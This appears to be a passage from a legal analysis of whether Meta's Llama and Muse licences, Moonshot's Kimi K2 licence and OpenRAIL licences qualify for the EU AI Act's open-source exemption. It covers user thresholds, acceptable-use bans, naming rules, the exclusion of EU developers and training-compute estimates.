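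A new version of the Open Source AI Definition would not by itself change the exemption. If the Court of Justice has to interpret "free and open-source licence", it could look to OSI's work to decide what a licence may restrict. It would have little scope to add OSI's rules on data and code, because Article 53(2) specifies what the provider must make public and includes neither.

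## Whether Llama and other restricted licences qualify

Several companies publish model weights under their own licences. The best known are those for Llama, Meta's family of language models. The guidelines don't name any company, but one of the restrictions they don't allow has been in every Llama licence since Llama 2 in 2023.

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) lets people use, copy, modify and distribute the models without paying royalties. On its own, this grant would satisfy the licence condition in Article 53(2), but the terms attached to it raise doubts about whether the licence as a whole does.

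### The user threshold

A company needs separate permission from Meta to use Llama 4 if its products, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release. Meta can refuse at its sole discretion. Fortune (2023) reported the same threshold in the Llama 2 licence and found it at odds with Mark Zuckerberg's praise of open source on launch day.

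Meta's clause disqualifies the Llama licence under the European Commission's guidelines. Paragraph 83 lists a requirement for additional licensing above a certain number of monthly active users as an example of a disqualifying restriction, and Meta's clause matches it almost exactly.

The 700-million-user clause in Llama 4's licence conflicts with Recital 102, even though it affects very few companies. The recital requires that people can exercise the four rights freely, and a company that has to ask a competitor for permission cannot. The clause also singles out companies for their size, which has nothing to do with safety. Meta could reply that Article 53(2) asks for a licence that grants the four rights, and that this one grants them to nearly everyone. The clause counts users only once, at release, so a start-up that builds on Llama 4 and later passes 700 million users keeps its licence.

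### The acceptable use policy

The licence requires everyone who uses the models to follow Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. Since the guidelines allow only specific and proportionate safety restrictions, each of the policy's prohibitions must be assessed separately. The table shows whether five of them are likely to be acceptable.

| What the policy forbids | Acceptable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
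| Activities covered by the chemical and biological weapons laws it names | Probably | The risk is grave and the ban is specific |
| Operating critical infrastructure | Doubtful | The ban applies however safe the application is |
| All military uses | Doubtful | It covers harmless work, such as translating a maintenance manual |
| Generating spam | Probably not | Most spam is a nuisance, not a significant risk to safety or rights |
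| Enabling functions that Meta has disabled | Probably not | This limits how people may modify the model |

The infrastructure ban is broad. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that an electricity company may not use Llama to manage a city's grid, whatever official certification the company holds. The Act is less restrictive, allowing AI safety components in critical infrastructure but treating them as high-risk.

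The last row shows a more basic problem. Paragraph 84 of the guidelines lets licensors restrict use in dangerous applications or domains, but it does not mention restrictions on modification, and paragraph 81 requires modification to be unrestricted. A developer who retrains Llama to restore a disabled function breaches the policy even if the function is harmless.

Meta also invites researchers and government agencies to request permission for prohibited uses, which it considers case by case. This may be sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the guidelines' requirement for objective criteria. Many other prohibitions, such as those on fraud and human trafficking, largely repeat the criminal law and would raise few problems, but the policy as a whole probably still fails to meet the guidelines.

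### Credit, names and training other models

Anyone who distributes Llama, or a product that contains it, must include a copy of the licence and prominently display "Built with Llama". Meta says a mention in a footnote to a four-page article would not be prominent enough. Copies of the model must also carry a copyright notice. These are attribution terms, which Recital 102 accepts.

A further rule, on naming, is harder to reconcile with a free and open-source licence. A developer who uses Llama or its outputs to train or improve another model, and then distributes that model, must give it a name that begins with "Llama". Meta acknowledges in its FAQ that such a model might not be based on Llama or incorporate it. A line in the documentation would give enough credit, whereas this rule controls what other developers call their products. The rule would also be unworkable if other companies copied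 it, because the name of a model trained on the outputs of two model families could not begin with both family names. The Commission might nevertheless accept the rule as a form of attribution.

Earlier versions were stricter about training. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences barred people from using the models or their outputs to improve any other large language model. Since Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, Meta has allowed this with attribution. The old ban would disqualify Llama 2 and Llama 3 by itself, because it restricts use to protect Meta from competition rather than to protect the public from danger. In later versions, the naming rule is the only condition on such training that still needs justifying. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) also contains the user threshold, the naming rule and the binding use policy, so the conclusions about them apply to that version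 too.

A less noticed clause in Llama's licence ends the licence of anyone who sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property. The guidelines do not discuss such clauses. Apache 2.0 has one that ends only the patent licence of someone who sues over patents, and the Commission is very unlikely to have meant to exclude Apache 2.0. Meta's clause would also affect a publisher that used Llama and sued over copyright in the training data. The clause has no obvious connection with attribution, copyleft or safety, so under a strict reading of the guidelines it would count against the licence.

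### The exclusion of EU developers

Under the use policy, Meta does not license Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. Both Llama 4 models that Meta published, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal, so a developer based in the EU has no licence for either.

Meta's exclusion of EU-based developers is the clearest reason its licence fails to qualify. The guidelines reject unfair discrimination by country of origin even in security checks, and Meta refuses these developers all four rights because of where they are based. It would also be strange to give a provider relief under EU law for a licence that it denies to the EU's own developers.

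An exclusion of this kind can also change who has to comply with the Act. Suppose a developer releases a model only outside the EU, and another company builds it into a product that it sells in the EU. Under paragraphs 58 and 59 of the guidelines, the developer normally counts as the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use of the model on the EU market, including inside other companies' products, the company selling the product becomes the provider instead.

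That company would then need a copyright policy and a training summary for a model it did not train. It would also have to write the technical documentation, since a licence that excludes the EU cannot qualify for the exemption. It would be breaching the licence unless it had special permission.

Meta's exclusion is narrower because it depends on where developers are based, not where they sell their products. According to the FAQ, a company based outside the EU may distribute products containing the multimodal models in the EU, and its customers there may use them. If a company in Chicago builds an app on Llama 4 and sells it in Germany, the company is the provider of the app, but Meta should remain the provider of the model.

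### When the licence makes no difference

For the largest published Llama model, none of these clauses affects the outcome. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the training compute was:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is nearly four times the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Unless Meta persuaded the Commission that the model was an exception, it could not claim the exemption even if it released the model under Apache 2.0. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has the same licence, but the same calculation with about 15 trillion tokens gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. The licence therefore affects whether Meta can claim the exemption for that model.

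Llama 4 probably also falls below the threshold. Scout and Maverick each use 17 billion parameters per token, and Meta trained them on about 40 trillion and 22 trillion tokens, so their training took roughly 4.1 × 10^24 and 2.2 × 10^24 operations. However, Meta used a much larger unreleased model as a teacher for Maverick. If the Commission also counted the teacher's training, Maverick could cross the threshold.

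Meta released all of these models before 2 August 2025, so it has until August 2027 to comply.

### The argument over the words "open source"

On 10 April 2025, five days after Llama 4's release, 31 members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to make clear that models with restrictions like Llama's are not open source under the Act. Their letter, available as the Open Source Initiative's *Mislabelling of Open Source AI* (2025), was addressed to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The signatories came from groups ranging from the Left to the centre-right and included Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act.

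The MEPs argued that Meta's AI was free and open only until a business wanted to compete with it. They also complained that large companies withheld code and information about training data, which small firms needed in order to assess risks to privacy and copyright.

The paper's two examples of anti-competitive terms were not quite accurate. It said that Meta prohibited the use of Llama to train other AI systems, but Meta had dropped that ban with Llama 3.1. It also said that anyone who built a highly successful system on Llama would have to negotiate a special licence, but that clause applies only to companies that were already above a size threshold when the Llama version was released. The broader complaint about competition was still fair, since the clause denies Meta's largest rivals an automatic right to use the model.

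Three months later, the Commission's guidelines gave the MEPs most of what they wanted on licences, but not on code and training data.

OSI had already rejected Llama's licence in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, which accused Meta of trying to redefine "open source" for its own benefit and called on the open-source community to object to Meta's open-washing. The licence clearly fails OSI's rules because the use policy breaks the ban on limits to use, and the user threshold and EU exclusion break the software definition's ban on discrimination against people or groups.

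Asked in its FAQ whether Llama models are open source, Meta answers that they have a "bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protection against misuse. It says the licence allows broad commercial use and lets developers redistribute what they build. This is a reasonable defence of Llama as a useful release, but it does not show that the licence meets the Act's test. The phrase "bespoke commercial" would also be awkward for Meta if it argued that the licence did.

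In *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) examined a theory that Meta so often called Llama open source partly because the Act favours "open source" models without requiring them to meet OSI's definition. He found the theory credible, but stressed that he was not a lawyer and had used a language model to search the Act's text. He later added a correction from the analyst Steve O'Grady, who pointed out that Meta had been misusing the term long before the Act, for instance over the licence for its React software in 2017.

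The dates leave it unclear whether the Act influenced Meta's decision to call Llama open source. Zuckerberg was using the term in July 2023, almost a year before the EU adopted the Act but a month after Parliament had backed an open-source exemption. A better reason to doubt the Act's influence is that the label has no legal effect, since the exemption depends on the terms of the licence. The exemption would also save a company of Meta's size very little. At most, the Act gave Meta one more reason to use a term that was already good publicity.

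### Meta's 2026 releases

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0 (Constellation Research, *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*). That licence meets the Act's licence requirement, as it did for Corvin. The model is unlikely to be classed as a systemic risk, since a model of this size would need more than 55 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations. Meta should therefore qualify for the exemption for this model if it also meets the conditions on published information and monetisation.

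Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026 under a new Muse Model License. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) describes the licence's terms. Developers pay nothing to adapt the model or include it in their own software. But a company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue over 12 months has passed $20 million.

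If the licence works as Riley describes, it does not qualify, because paragraph 83 rules out requiring a separate commercial licence for specific uses, and hosting is a specific use. The clause may also amount to monetisation, because paragraph 86 covers models that are free for some but require payment above a certain scale. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the terms "allow many developers to use the model for free", which implies that others may have to pay.

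The remaining terms resemble Llama's. Products must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open", which is acceptable as attribution. The bans on military and critical infrastructure uses raise the same doubts about proportionality as before. Meta accurately calls the model "open-weight" in its announcement.

The model may be too large for the exemption in any case. It has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion for each token. It would therefore cross the systemic-risk threshold at about 40 trillion training tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 4 Scout. Further training, such as reinforcement learning, would add to the total.

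Unlike the Llama models, Muse Spark Open has no period of grace, so the documentation should already exist.

### Kimi and OpenRAIL

Some licences are harder to classify than Meta's. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K2 model in July 2025 under a modified version of the MIT licence, a very permissive software licence. The modification requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly active users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K2" in their user interface.

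Moonshot's licence should probably qualify, although a literal reading of paragraph 83 might exclude it, because that paragraph rules out usage restrictions triggered by user numbers. The Commission's example of such a restriction is a requirement for additional licensing, and nobody needs Moonshot's permission or has to pay it. Recital 102 allows attribution requirements, so Moonshot could have required every user to give the same credit, and it makes little sense to treat the licence as less free because the requirement applies to fewer people.

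OpenRAIL licences, a family of "responsible AI licences", pose a different problem because they forbid a list of harmful uses. They otherwise let people use, modify and distribute a model without paying, even commercially. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must impose the same restrictions on the next user. The 2022 version for the image generator Stable Diffusion forbids, among other things, exploiting children, giving medical advice and making fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights.

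The duty to pass on the restrictions resembles copyleft, so it should be acceptable if the restrictions are. Several restrictions protect fundamental rights, which paragraph 84 expressly mentions. The ban on medical advice is harder to defend, because it covers a well-tested tool for doctors as well as an unsafe chatbot. An OpenRAIL licence with a short, precise list of restrictions could therefore qualify under the guidelines, but this one probably restricts too much.

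### Whether publishers rely on the exemption

The owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, which had an OpenRAIL licence, said in a Hugging Face discussion that it had deprecated both models partly to get ahead of the Act's requirements. *Studying AI Act Mentions* includes few other such explanations. For that paper, University of Passau researchers collected the site's public records up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained its power to fine providers.

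Repository cards are the pages that describe a model, dataset or application. Of more than 4.2 million cards, only 1,394 mentioned the Act. Two coders classified 1,129 of these as statements about compliance or responsibility, often only a sentence or a paragraph long. Only nine contained a claim that all or part of the Act did not apply. In one of them, the owner treated the Commission's indicative threshold of 10^23 operations as if it were part of the Act.

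The researchers suspected that silent publishers were relying on the exemption, but did not test this. Some of those publishers may never have heard of the Act.

They offer more useful evidence on licences, citing earlier work by Stalnaker and colleagues that found only 37.8% of models on the site declared a licence in machine-readable form. Some of the others may state their terms in ordinary text. But if a publisher grants no licence, copyright law generally does not allow others to modify or share the model, and the publisher cannot claim the exemption even if the weights are easy to download.
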